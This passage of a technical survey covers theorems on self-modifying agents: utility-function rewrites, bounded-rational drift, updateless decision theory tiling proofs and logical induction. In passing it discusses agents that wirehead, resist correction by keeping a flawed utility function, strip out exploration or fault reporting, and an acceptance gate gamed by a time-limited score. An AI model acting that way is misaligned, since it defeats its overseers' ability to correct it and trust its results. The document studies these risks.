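The gate accepts every change because the time-limited score rises each time. Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating the programs with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost solutions. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the changes adapted to the schedule of these checks. Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, although that doesn't mean a person would judge better.

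### Maximisers that value every option correctly

Even if an agent could work out the value of every option, it might make bad use of its ability to modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does depends on how it values the future.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent makes two choices at each step: an action in the world, and the policy that will make the next choice. It can choose only policies that have names, such as computer programs, because there are always more policies than names. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing a rewrite.

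- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts it as if its present policy would go on making the choices.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will make the choices.

In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Suppose the agent would average 0.6 per step if it kept playing well, and 0.1 by its original standard if it stopped caring about chess. If it leaves its utility function alone, the future from the next step on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent values the rewrite at 6, the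 same as making no change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent values the rewrite at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so it leaves its utility function alone.

The main theorem is that if the initial policy is optimal for a realistic agent, every policy the agent later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original utility function. A rewrite that would lead to a worse choice after some possible observation has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the initial policy, because the model gives every observation a positive probability. A maximiser therefore won't choose it. The same argument applies at each later step.

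The theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard established only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The proofs for satisficers couldn't provide such a guarantee, because options that reach a satisficer's threshold can differ in value. Options that are tied for a maximiser are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks.

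The agent may still replace its program with a very different one, as long as the new program does equally well in the situations the agent will actually reach. The new program may behave badly in situations that the agent's own choices rule out.

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent knows exactly how each rewrite will affect its later choices, so the Vingean principle plays no part. Its beliefs give the probability of each observation after any action, including actions it will never take, which removes the five-and-ten problem. The environment and the utility function are also affected only by what the agent does in the world, not by which program it runs.

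Preserving the original utility function is a disadvantage if the designers got that function wrong, because the agent will resist correction. The agent may also remove features that lower its expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues give random exploration as an example. If a designer added exploration to make the values of untaken actions well defined, the agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring.

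### Maximisers that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that, for one kind of imperfection, an agent can be nearly a perfect maximiser without being nearly as safe as one. They use the same model but make the agent an ε-optimiser, which means that the value it expects to achieve is within ε of the best possible. It is in effect a satisficer whose threshold is just below the maximum.

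In the worst case, after t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's expected loss of future value is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the value of receiving a utility of 1 at every step, which is the most that anyone could lose. The first term comes from discounting, because a loss of δ that begins at step t reduces the value at the start by only γ^(t−1)·δ. The agent's choices at the start are acceptable as long as this reduction is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

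Let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.99, so that the most the agent can achieve is 100. The permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps. It is about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and by step 918 it exceeds the maximum of 100. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. The permitted loss then doubles about every 7 steps and exceeds the maximum by step 67. Agents that care less about the future can therefore deteriorate faster.

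Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. An agent can do useful work for a reward of 1 or do nothing for a reward of 0. At each step it hands over to another policy, and every policy works until a certain step and then stops forever. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, they can stop after step 917. Judged from the start, the agent seems to lose less than 0.01 out of 100.

A program that never rewrote itself but contained a timer could also stop after step 917, and would look just as good at the start. Self-modification makes a difference if the original program would have stayed within ε of the best at every later decision. Such a program never loses more than ε of the remaining value while it stays in charge, but it can hand over to a program without that guarantee.

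How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers really care so little about step 918, they have lost less than 0.01. If they discounted only to make planning manageable, they may lose everything they wanted from the agent in the long run. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical agent would deteriorate like this. People in the model also have no way to correct the agent.

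By contrast, an agent that maximises perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. This limit doesn't grow with time, because each version of the agent still does what is best according to the same slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor.

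A loss that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step until something goes wrong, and nothing after that. One action is safe, and the other has a probability of 2ε of ending the rewards each time the agent takes it. The agent wrongly believes that both carry a risk of ε, so it may choose the dangerous one every time. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent's estimate of each risk is off by one percentage point, and it can lose about two thirds of the value it could have had.

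## Tiling proofs for maximisers that know what their choices are worth

Everitt and colleagues' perfectly rational maximisers have no reason to change their goals, but they know exactly how each rewrite would affect their later choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues try to prove a similar result for an agent that knows how its later self will decide but not what it will decide. They start with two simpler theorems.

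### Choosing what one would have committed to

The theorems are about agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows, whereas under most decision theories an agent takes the action that is best given everything it has learned.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which these two questions have different answers. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In Demski and colleagues' version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have handed over the 10 dollars on heads. (Nesov's own stakes were 100 and 10,000 dollars.)

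Suppose the coin has landed heads. An agent that updates on this fact compares losing 10 dollars with losing nothing, so it refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent still uses the probabilities it had before the toss, so it pays.

The agent that updates doesn't tile in this problem. If it can rewrite itself before the toss, it will become an agent that pays, because this raises its expected winnings from 0 to 45 dollars. Threats also give it a reason to rewrite itself. It may want others to believe that it will punish a breach of contract even if doing so harms it too, but once the breach has happened, an agent that updates will choose to avoid that harm. A UDT agent already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it seems to have no need to rewrite its code. Demski and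 colleagues knew of no published theorem that showed this and set out to prove one.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each observation separately. Let

E(u | a at o)

be the agent's expected utility, according to its prior, given that it responds to observation o with action a. After observing o, the agent takes the action for which this number is highest. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong entry, starts from a rule that conditions on both the action and the observations, and obtains UDT 1.0 by dropping the observations. What the agent has observed still determines which response it is choosing, but doesn't change the probabilities.

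Dai's 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, which assigns an action to every possible observation. According to McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every policy without using any input, selects the best one, and then responds to its input as that policy specifies.

### Self-modifying actions and effective policies

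Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two versions with a game. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and nothing for a mixture. It remembers these rules throughout.

Now suppose the agent is a robot with another option in the first round, green+, which presses the green button and also rewires the robot to press green in the second round. Demski and colleagues call such an action self-modifying. They pair each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For green+, that action is just pressing green.

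Every policy then has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. To find it, we replace each self-modifying action with its look-alike and change the policy to include the responses that the self-modification would have forced. For example, suppose the robot's policy is to choose green+ in the first round and red in the second. The rewiring overrides the red, so the effective policy is to press green in both rounds.

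This procedure has to end, and it has to give the same answer whatever order we make the replacements in. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude problems in which modifications loop endlessly or two modifications compete to set the same response. They also treat every modification as certain to work, and say they aren't convinced their approach here is the best one. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a note from January 2026, Demski describes a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers it an incremental improvement.

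### A theorem for UDT 1.1

No tiling theorem can hold in every environment, because an environment could punish agents that tile. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they reach their decisions. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ or running on a particular kind of processor.

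The first form of this assumption that they need is Policy Fairness, which holds when any two policies with the same effective policy also have the same expected utility. A short proof then shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1).

1. Let π be any self-modifying policy, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. eff(π) contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy.
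3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that involves no self-modification.

In the game, the policy of pressing green+ and then red is worth 10 dollars, the same as pressing green twice, so UDT 1.1 has nothing to gain from the rewiring.

The theorem involves no trust between separate decisions, because a single calculation settles both rounds before the first one starts. When the robot reaches the second round, it only has to look up its response. It could repeat the calculation instead, but the first-round robot would still have chosen the second response itself, without reasoning about another decision-maker.

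Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic as well as unsatisfying. Two possible actions and 20 possible observations already give more than a million policies. A powerful agent can't work out its response to every situation in advance, so it has to do new thinking when a situation arises. The Vingean principle requires a proof that allows for this new thinking. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it considers each response while uncertain about the others.

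### Why separate choices need coordination

That uncertainty can lead a UDT 1.0 agent to a bad result. Suppose that in each round the robot is 90 per cent sure that it will press red in the other round, whatever it does now. Its options are worth

red: 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 dollars

green: 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar.

It presses red in both rounds and gets 5 dollars when it could have had 10. The robot chooses red whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice will be red. (If it couldn't tell the rounds apart, it would have just one response to choose, and UDT 1.0 would press green.)

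If green+ is available in the first round, the robot values it at 10 dollars, because the rewiring guarantees that it presses green twice. This is more than 4.50 dollars, so the robot strictly prefers to modify itself. The environment is fair, because it pays for pressing green twice however the robot comes to do it. So fairness alone isn't enough for UDT 1.0 to tile. Demski and colleagues describe the incentive in such cases as an incentive to move towards UDT 1.1.

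To exclude these cases, they assume Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if the agent judges some policy as a whole to be at least as good as its actual policy, it must also judge each of that policy's responses, taken one at a time, to be at least as good as its actual response. The robot that presses red twice violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is better as a whole, by 10 dollars to 5, but pressing green in a single round looks worse, by 1 dollar to 4.50.

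Theorem 2 says that under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

1. Suppose that after some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every action that isn't self-modifying. Then its actual policy π assigns a self-modifying action m to o.
2. By Policy Fairness, eff(π) is as good as π.
3. By Policy Coordination, the response that eff(π) gives to o is at least as good as m.
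4. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts line 1.

Demski and colleagues object to the coordination assumption. They argue that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of anything about its decision procedure. The proof supports their objection. It applies Policy Coordination to only one policy, eff(π), and for that policy the assumption is that some unmodified response is at least as good as m, which is almost exactly what the theorem was supposed to establish.

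### A proof about the decision procedure

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion, but the agent reasons about how it will make its later decision. Let o be the present observation and o′ the later one. Let m be a self-modifying action available at o, and let m̂ be its look-alike. Let a be any action at o that isn't self-modifying, and a′ any action at o′.

The proof also uses two descriptions of the later action. Let J be the action at o′ in the best pair, the pair (a, a′) with the highest E(u | a at o, a′ at o′). Let K be the action at o′ that looks best by itself, the one with the highest E(u | a′ at o′). The agent may understand both descriptions without knowing which action either one refers to, just as someone can understand "the tallest person in the room" without knowing who it is.

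Demski and colleagues make five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: m forces exactly one response, r at o′. This response isn't self-modifying, and m can't alter the choice that led to m itself.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: E(u | m at o) = E(u | m̂ at o, r at o′). Forcing r is worth the same as taking the look-alike when the agent would respond with r anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "the best a now, and J later" at least as highly as the best pair of particular actions.
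- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that J and K are the same action.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it is certain that it will take K at o′.

The proof is a chain that starts from the value of the modification. In each line, "max" means the highest value over the actions listed after it.

1. From Fine-Grained Fairness: E(u | m at o) = E(u | m̂ at o, r at o′)
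2. Because m̂ is one of the actions a: this is at most max over a of E(u | a at o, r at o′)
3. Because r is one of the actions a′: this is at most max over a and a′ of E(u | a at o, a′ at o′)
4. From Faith in Joint Argmax: this is at most max over a of E(u | a at o, J at o′)
5. From Action Coordination: this equals max over a of E(u | a at o, K at o′)
6. From Knowledge of Decision Procedure: this equals max over a of E(u | a at o)

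The last line is the value of the best action that leaves the agent unchanged, so m is worth no more than that action. Since m could be any self-modifying action, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action to the best one that leaves it unchanged.

The first three lines compare the modification with the best the agent could do if it chose both actions now. Line 4 replaces the particular later action with a description of it. In this step the agent goes from controlling the later decision to trusting it, which is why Demski and colleagues consider the result Vingean. The last two lines show that the later self, deciding by its own rule, will take the described action.

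Limited Self-Modification makes it possible to compare actions in pairs. If a self-modifying action m forced responses to ten later observations, the proof would need assumptions about combinations of eleven actions. If m forced another self-modifying action, it could start a chain of self-modifications.

The game shows how much depends on what the robot believes about its other choice.

| Probability of green in the other round | Value of red | Value of green | Value of green+ |
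|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.50 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 9 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, Action Coordination fails. The best pair is green twice, so J is green, but red looks best by itself, so K is red. In the second row, green is best by both tests, and a robot with this belief will press green twice and collect 10 dollars. It still strictly prefers green+, because it isn't certain that it will press green twice. The preference disappears only in the last row.

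### What Faith in Joint Argmax requires

The second row is a failure of trust between two decisions that agree. Another example makes the assumption behind it easier to see. Suppose an agent's later self will choose between action x, worth 7, and action y, worth 5, and the agent can hard-code x now. If it leaves the choice open, it is 80 per cent sure that its later self will choose x. The open choice is then worth

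0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6.

Hard-coding x is worth 7, so the agent hard-codes it, even though its later self is also a maximiser and would probably have chosen x anyway. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the agent to value the open choice at 7 or more.

The agent can doubt whether it will later choose x over y, even though it knows its own decision rule and already values x above y, because it can have an expectation without being certain what that expectation is. For example, an agent that satisfies Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle knows each of its probabilities only to within an interval. To predict its later choice, the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and it may get the comparison between x and y wrong.

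Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. An agent could reasonably be expected to know in the abstract that choosing the best action achieves the highest available value, but this agent also has to know what that value is, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

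Little of the principle seems to remain for an agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws. By the last two assumptions, the agent is certain that its later self will take J. Supposing that it takes J therefore adds no information, and the open choice is worth the average of x and y, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. An average of 7 and 5 can't reach 7 unless the 5 has no weight. In general, after its best first action, the agent must be certain that its later self won't take any action worse than the best. If only one action is best, the agent must be certain that its later self will take that one.

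The agent can still be unsure what it will do, because it doesn't know what it will observe. But it has to know its best response to each observation in advance, apart from ties. This puts it in nearly the same position as a UDT 1.1 agent that has already chosen its whole policy.

The best pair, on the other side of the comparison, is chosen from all pairs, including those with later actions that the agent is certain it won't take. Under the usual definition of conditional expectation, conditioning on such an action requires division by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the agent doesn't yet know its own policy. But if every later action has positive probability, the argument about averages implies that all of them are equally good after the best first action. The later decision then makes no difference, so the agent doesn't need to trust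 whoever makes it. Applying the theorem to a decision that matters requires another way to assign values to actions with probability 0.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 forum post, gives an earlier proof for expected utility maximisers that has a similar conflict. The proof requires the agent to explore, so that the conditional expectations are well defined, but also requires its later self always to take the best action.

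A small failure has a limited effect. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* observes that the error enters the chain only once, at line 4, and that no later line makes it larger. An agent that undervalues the open choice by 0.4, as in the example, can therefore prefer a modification by at most 0.4.

### Other ways to fill the gap

Demski and colleagues include an earlier version of Theorem 3 in an appendix. It keeps the agent's first action fixed and requires only the best later response to it. The chain is shorter and reaches a stronger conclusion, that a self-modifying action is worth no more than its own look-alike. In Theorem 3, the unmodified action that matches the self-modifying one need not be its look-alike.

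The drawback is a stronger coordination assumption, under which the agent doesn't expect that learning one response would change which other response is best. The game with the red and green buttons violates this assumption whatever the robot believes, because green is best if the other choice is green and red is best if the other choice is red. Action Coordination can hold in this game, since it requires only that the later self choose the action from the best pair. Demski and colleagues judged the version in the main text to be better.

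The 2018 post uses a different set-up, in which the agent selects an action and a successor program at every step. It assumes that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of whichever action the agent actually takes. This assumption has the same role as Faith in Joint Argmax, and the agent that valued an open choice at 6.6 and an actual choice of x at 7 would violate it.

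A causal decision theorist, which considers only what its choice causes, can also violate it. Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails against a perfect predictor and wins only if the predictor guesses wrong. The agent may value heads and tails at ½ each while predicting that it will win nothing when it acts. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction values heads, tails and "some action" equally, at 0.

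The post also shows that fairness isn't enough if the agent can't tell what another program would do. In its example, an environment rewards a particular dance. The agent is fairly sure that it remembers the steps, but another program certainly knows them. Becoming that program is then better than any single movement the agent could choose, although the environment rewards only the movements. The post therefore assumes that the agent can compute the other program's next move and copy it without giving up its own way of making decisions.

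*Understanding Trust* avoids this difficulty because each of its self-modifying actions comes with a list of the responses it forces. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent would edit its source code, and would have to understand the edit well enough to work out which responses it forces. For a large edit, that could be as hard as predicting a successor.

The 2018 proof also assumes that the agent trusts its future expectations even after it supposes some further fact. A commenter questioned whether this was reasonable. The post's author replied that the proof uses the assumption only for facts that the future agent will already have settled, but later became less confident that the assumption holds for every such fact.

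### Modifications that carry different evidence

Fine-Grained Fairness can fail even when the environment isn't hostile. UDT treats an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, and a decision to hard-code an action may be evidence about different agents than a later decision to take that action.

Suppose an engineer can either hard-code an action into a machine or leave the choice to the machine, which will be far more capable by the time it has to act. The action pays $1 for every other agent that takes it. Hard-coding the action is evidence that 50 other engineers will do the same, while the machine choosing it is evidence that 10 other machines will choose it too. Hard-coding is therefore worth $50 and the machine's later choice is worth $10, even though the machine behaves the same way in both cases.

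Fine-Grained Fairness requires the two to be equal, so it excludes this example. But an agent that preferred hard-coding here would not obviously be making a mistake. A designer who relies on the assumption is therefore partly making a claim about which other agents exist and how their decisions relate to the agent's own. The assumption is most plausible when the two decisions are close in time and the agent reasons similarly at both, and least plausible when the successor is very different from its predecessor.

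### Further limits

Demski and colleagues call their restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". They expect that Limited Self-Modification can be weakened considerably, but not removed. An agent that changes itself permanently may alter its responses to infinitely many observations, and no agent can observe all the consequences in finite time. A theorem about agents that learn will therefore have to limit which modifications it covers.

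They also note that expectations about one's own expectations need a consistent theory of self-referential probability. Using Christiano and colleagues' framework would make the proof more rigorous, but the agent would still be unrealistic because that framework isn't computationally feasible.

All three theorems show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It could still do so whenever the options are tied, and ties are common. In the game, green+ followed by red is worth the same as green followed by green, so UDT 1.1 could choose either policy. A designer can add a rule that breaks ties in favour of leaving the agent unchanged, as the 2018 post does.

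Such a rule preserves the way the agent makes decisions, but not behaviour that has no effect on the agent's expected utility. Suppose designers want a machine to report faults, but reporting never affects its expected utility. The theorems imply that the machine has no motive to rewrite itself so that it never reports faults, but the unmodified machine has no motive to report them either.

The agent also evaluates everything by its own prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the coin in the counterfactual mugging always lands heads, but the agent's prior assigns probability 1 to a fair coin. The agent will pay 10 dollars every time it plays and see no gain in changing, because by its prior each game is still worth 45 dollars. Its trust in its later self is consistent even though both hold the same false belief.

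In each theorem, every decision uses the same prior and the same utility function. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help people judge when to trust an AI, but a person and an AI can have different priors and different utility functions. According to *Abram Demski*, his research mentor profile at MATS, he has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling trust between agents that do update on what they learn.

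## Maximisers that cannot compute every consequence

An agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws can't be uncertain about arithmetic. One of those laws is that if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a fact of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit.

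Demski and colleagues proved their 2025 theorems for agents whose beliefs cannot change through thinking alone. But a predecessor builds a successor largely because the successor will work out things the predecessor has not had time to, so a realistic theorem must allow for such changes in belief.

### A market in sentences

The standard argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for an agent with limited time. If the agent sells a bet for 10 cents on a digit it has not had time to compute, a bookmaker who has already computed the digit can take its money without risk.

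In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. They require only that no efficient betting strategy can keep winning forever.

- On day n, the price of a sentence φ is Pₙ(φ). A share in φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
- A theorem prover adds sentences to a list of proved sentences each day.
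- A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. A small change in prices may change its orders only slightly.
- A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value is possible if the sentences proved so far don't rule it out.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Many other properties follow, including that prices must converge. If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time, forever.

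Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem a day, each with a very long proof. A trader could buy every theorem priced well under a dollar, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. The price of the nth theorem on day n must therefore approach 1 dollar, even if the proof arrives years later. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

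Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices. On day n, it combines the traders, each with a limited budget, into a single firm and searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices. The firm can't gain more than 1 dollar in total, but it would gain without limit if any efficient trader could exploit the market, so no efficient trader can.

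The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its good properties appear only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. It also doesn't make decisions, so a designer who wants a maximiser has to add a way to choose actions.

### What self-trust guarantees

A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that the theory has no proof of a contradiction within a stated length limit, but not that the theory is consistent. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction has g(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for stronger theories such as ZFC, if they are consistent. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which has no length limit and which Gödel's theorem shows the theory cannot prove if it is consistent, converges to a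 value strictly between 0 and 1.

Trusting a theory is different from trusting one's own later beliefs. Let m = f(n) be a later day, where f(n) > n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). One result is that today's price is, in the limit, what the agent expects the later price to be:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n.

An agent's current probability for a sentence can equal the average probability it expects its later self to assign, even if it doesn't trust that later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is certain that its later self will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. It expects its later self to assign φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The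 average is 0.5, which matches its current probability, although the agent expects its later self to be wrong in both cases.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences and δₙ a sequence of positive margins, both of which an efficient program can write out. Let pₙ be a sequence of probabilities, which may depend on the market's prices up to day n. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)].

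Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is a gradual test of whether the later price exceeds pₙ. It is 0 when that price is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 as the price reaches pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 for higher prices. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to 0 as n grows.

In the example, let pₙ be 0.9. The left side is 0, because φ is never true when the later self believes it, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A logical inductor can't keep making that mistake. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95, it must give φ at least about 0.95 under that supposition, however unlikely φ seems now.

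The softened test is necessary because of sentences like "on day m, my price will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that the price will be 0.5 or more, it can see that the sentence is false, so it should give the sentence a probability of 0, not 0.5. The theorem would therefore be false with a sharp test. The softened test gives the agent only approximate information about its later price, so it can't outguess its later self.

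If the agent is nearly certain that its later price will not exceed pₙ, both sides of the theorem's inequality are close to 0, and it holds whatever the agent thinks about the case where the price does exceed pₙ. Self-trust is therefore weak in situations the agent hardly ever expects to be in, and rewriting its own program may well lead to one.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

Self-trust concerns the accuracy of beliefs, but a small case shows how it might lead to tiling, which concerns the quality of choices. Tomorrow an agent will choose between x and y, whose values it is still computing. Today it expects each to be worth 6. It also expects that by tomorrow its estimates will be either 9 for x and 3 for y, or the reverse, with equal probability. Hard-coding x today has an expected value of 6. If the agent trusts tomorrow's estimates, leaving the choice open has an expected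 value of 9, because it will pick whichever option it then estimates at 9.

An agent that already knew every consequence would have no such reason to wait. But the figure of 9 also depends on assuming that "whatever I choose tomorrow" is worth as much as the particular option that will look best tomorrow.

Sam Eisenstat built a theorem on this idea for a restricted agent that takes action 0 or 1 on each turn. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of actions. The function is continuous, so a long enough initial stretch of actions determines the utility to any desired precision, and later actions matter less and less. The theorem therefore rescales utility on each turn so that a late bad choice doesn't look harmless. The expectations come from a logical inductor whose traders can see past actions. The agent plugs each action into the utility function and takes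 the one with the higher expected utility.

The proof assumes that, in the limit, the agent values "the action I take" as highly as the best particular action. This must hold even if another program had chosen the last few actions, up to a fixed number, and the error must shrink at a rate that an efficient program can bound. It follows that, for any program B that can compute its actions efficiently, the rescaled gain the agent expects from letting B choose its actions for a fixed number of steps tends to zero or becomes negative.

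For one step, the agent can work out B's next action and compare it with its own best action, which its rule for choosing guarantees is worth at least as much. For two steps, the agent considers what it will expect on the next turn, after B has made the first choice. Its later self will again prefer its own best action to B's. The agent's present expectations match what it expects its later ones to be, so it has the same preference now. The same argument applies to each further step.

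The number of steps has to stay fixed because each step relies on its own approximate equality. Every equality eventually holds, but some may take longer than others. If day n requires n equalities and the kth holds only from day 2k, half of the equalities required on any day do not yet hold. An agent may then refuse to begin a long plan that would clearly succeed if carried through, because it slightly doubts at each step that it will continue. If it is 99 per cent confident of continuing at each of 100 independent steps, it gives itself a 37 per cent chance of completing the plan.

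B is restricted too, because the agent has to compute B's actions in advance. B therefore can't respond to an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate, or to the agent's own future prices. So the theorem doesn't cover replacements that reason as well as the agent does, which are the ones a predecessor would most like to build.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to do better. Three of its assumptions are that choosing in the abstract is worth as much as the particular choice the agent makes, that the environment is fair, and that the agent can work out and copy another program's next move. The fourth is that the agent trusts its later expectations even after it supposes some further fact φ:

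E_now[E_later(U) | φ] = E_now[U | φ].

The post calls the fourth assumption "emphatically false in general". For example, suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent's later self will not have seen the coin. Given heads, the bet is worth 10 dollars, but the later self will still expect 5, so the left side of the assumption is 5 and the right side is 10.

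The proof needs the assumption only for facts that the later self can check, such as which action the agent has just taken. But it doesn't establish the result for logical inductors, because it uses exact equalities and logical inductors satisfy only approximate ones.

The post also goes through nine obstacles that emerged from Eisenstat's restricted theorem.

| Obstacle | Treatment in the preliminary proof |
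|---|---|
| Plugging actions into a fixed utility function ignores anyone who predicts the agent | The agent conditions on "I take this action" |
| A long sequence of actions is so improbable that estimates conditional on it are unstable | The agent looks one step ahead |
| The agent needs a short way to refer to its own past actions | It defines them by the starting program and the chain of successors |
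| A later self may have forgotten what the present one knows | Not solved |
| The agent must work out a rival program's actions in advance | Only the later self has to know the rival's next action |
| An environment can punish the agent for choosing as it does | Excluded by the assumption of fairness |
| The agent gets no evidence about rewrites it never makes | Partly solved, by assuming that only actions matter |
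| The agent must translate its own future choice into a particular action | Avoided in the same way as working out a rival's actions |
| Small errors add up over a long chain of successors | Not addressed |

The gap in the last row is the most serious for a proof about an endless line of agents. Looking only one step ahead may stop errors from compounding, but the proof can't show this because it assumes there are no errors.

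### Choosing by a prior that has not had time to think

An updateless agent chooses by its prior, which is a poor guide if the agent formed it after very little computation. A logical inductor's first prices can be nearly anything. If the inductor's price for "this digit of π is even" was 0.99 on the first day, an agent that stuck to that price would keep betting on an even digit after computing that the digit is odd.

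Demski and colleagues hope to limit the damage by treating thinking like ordinary evidence. In their version of the counterfactual mugging, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses, which might suggest a 95 per cent chance of heads.

If Omega's reward on tails depends only on what the agent would have done after seeing these same tosses, paying has an expected value of 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. In general, it pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11.

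Now suppose the reward depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after these tosses then also earns the agent money in cases where the tosses came out differently. Before any tosses, tails had a probability of 0.5, so paying is worth 0.95 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $40.50, and the agent pays.

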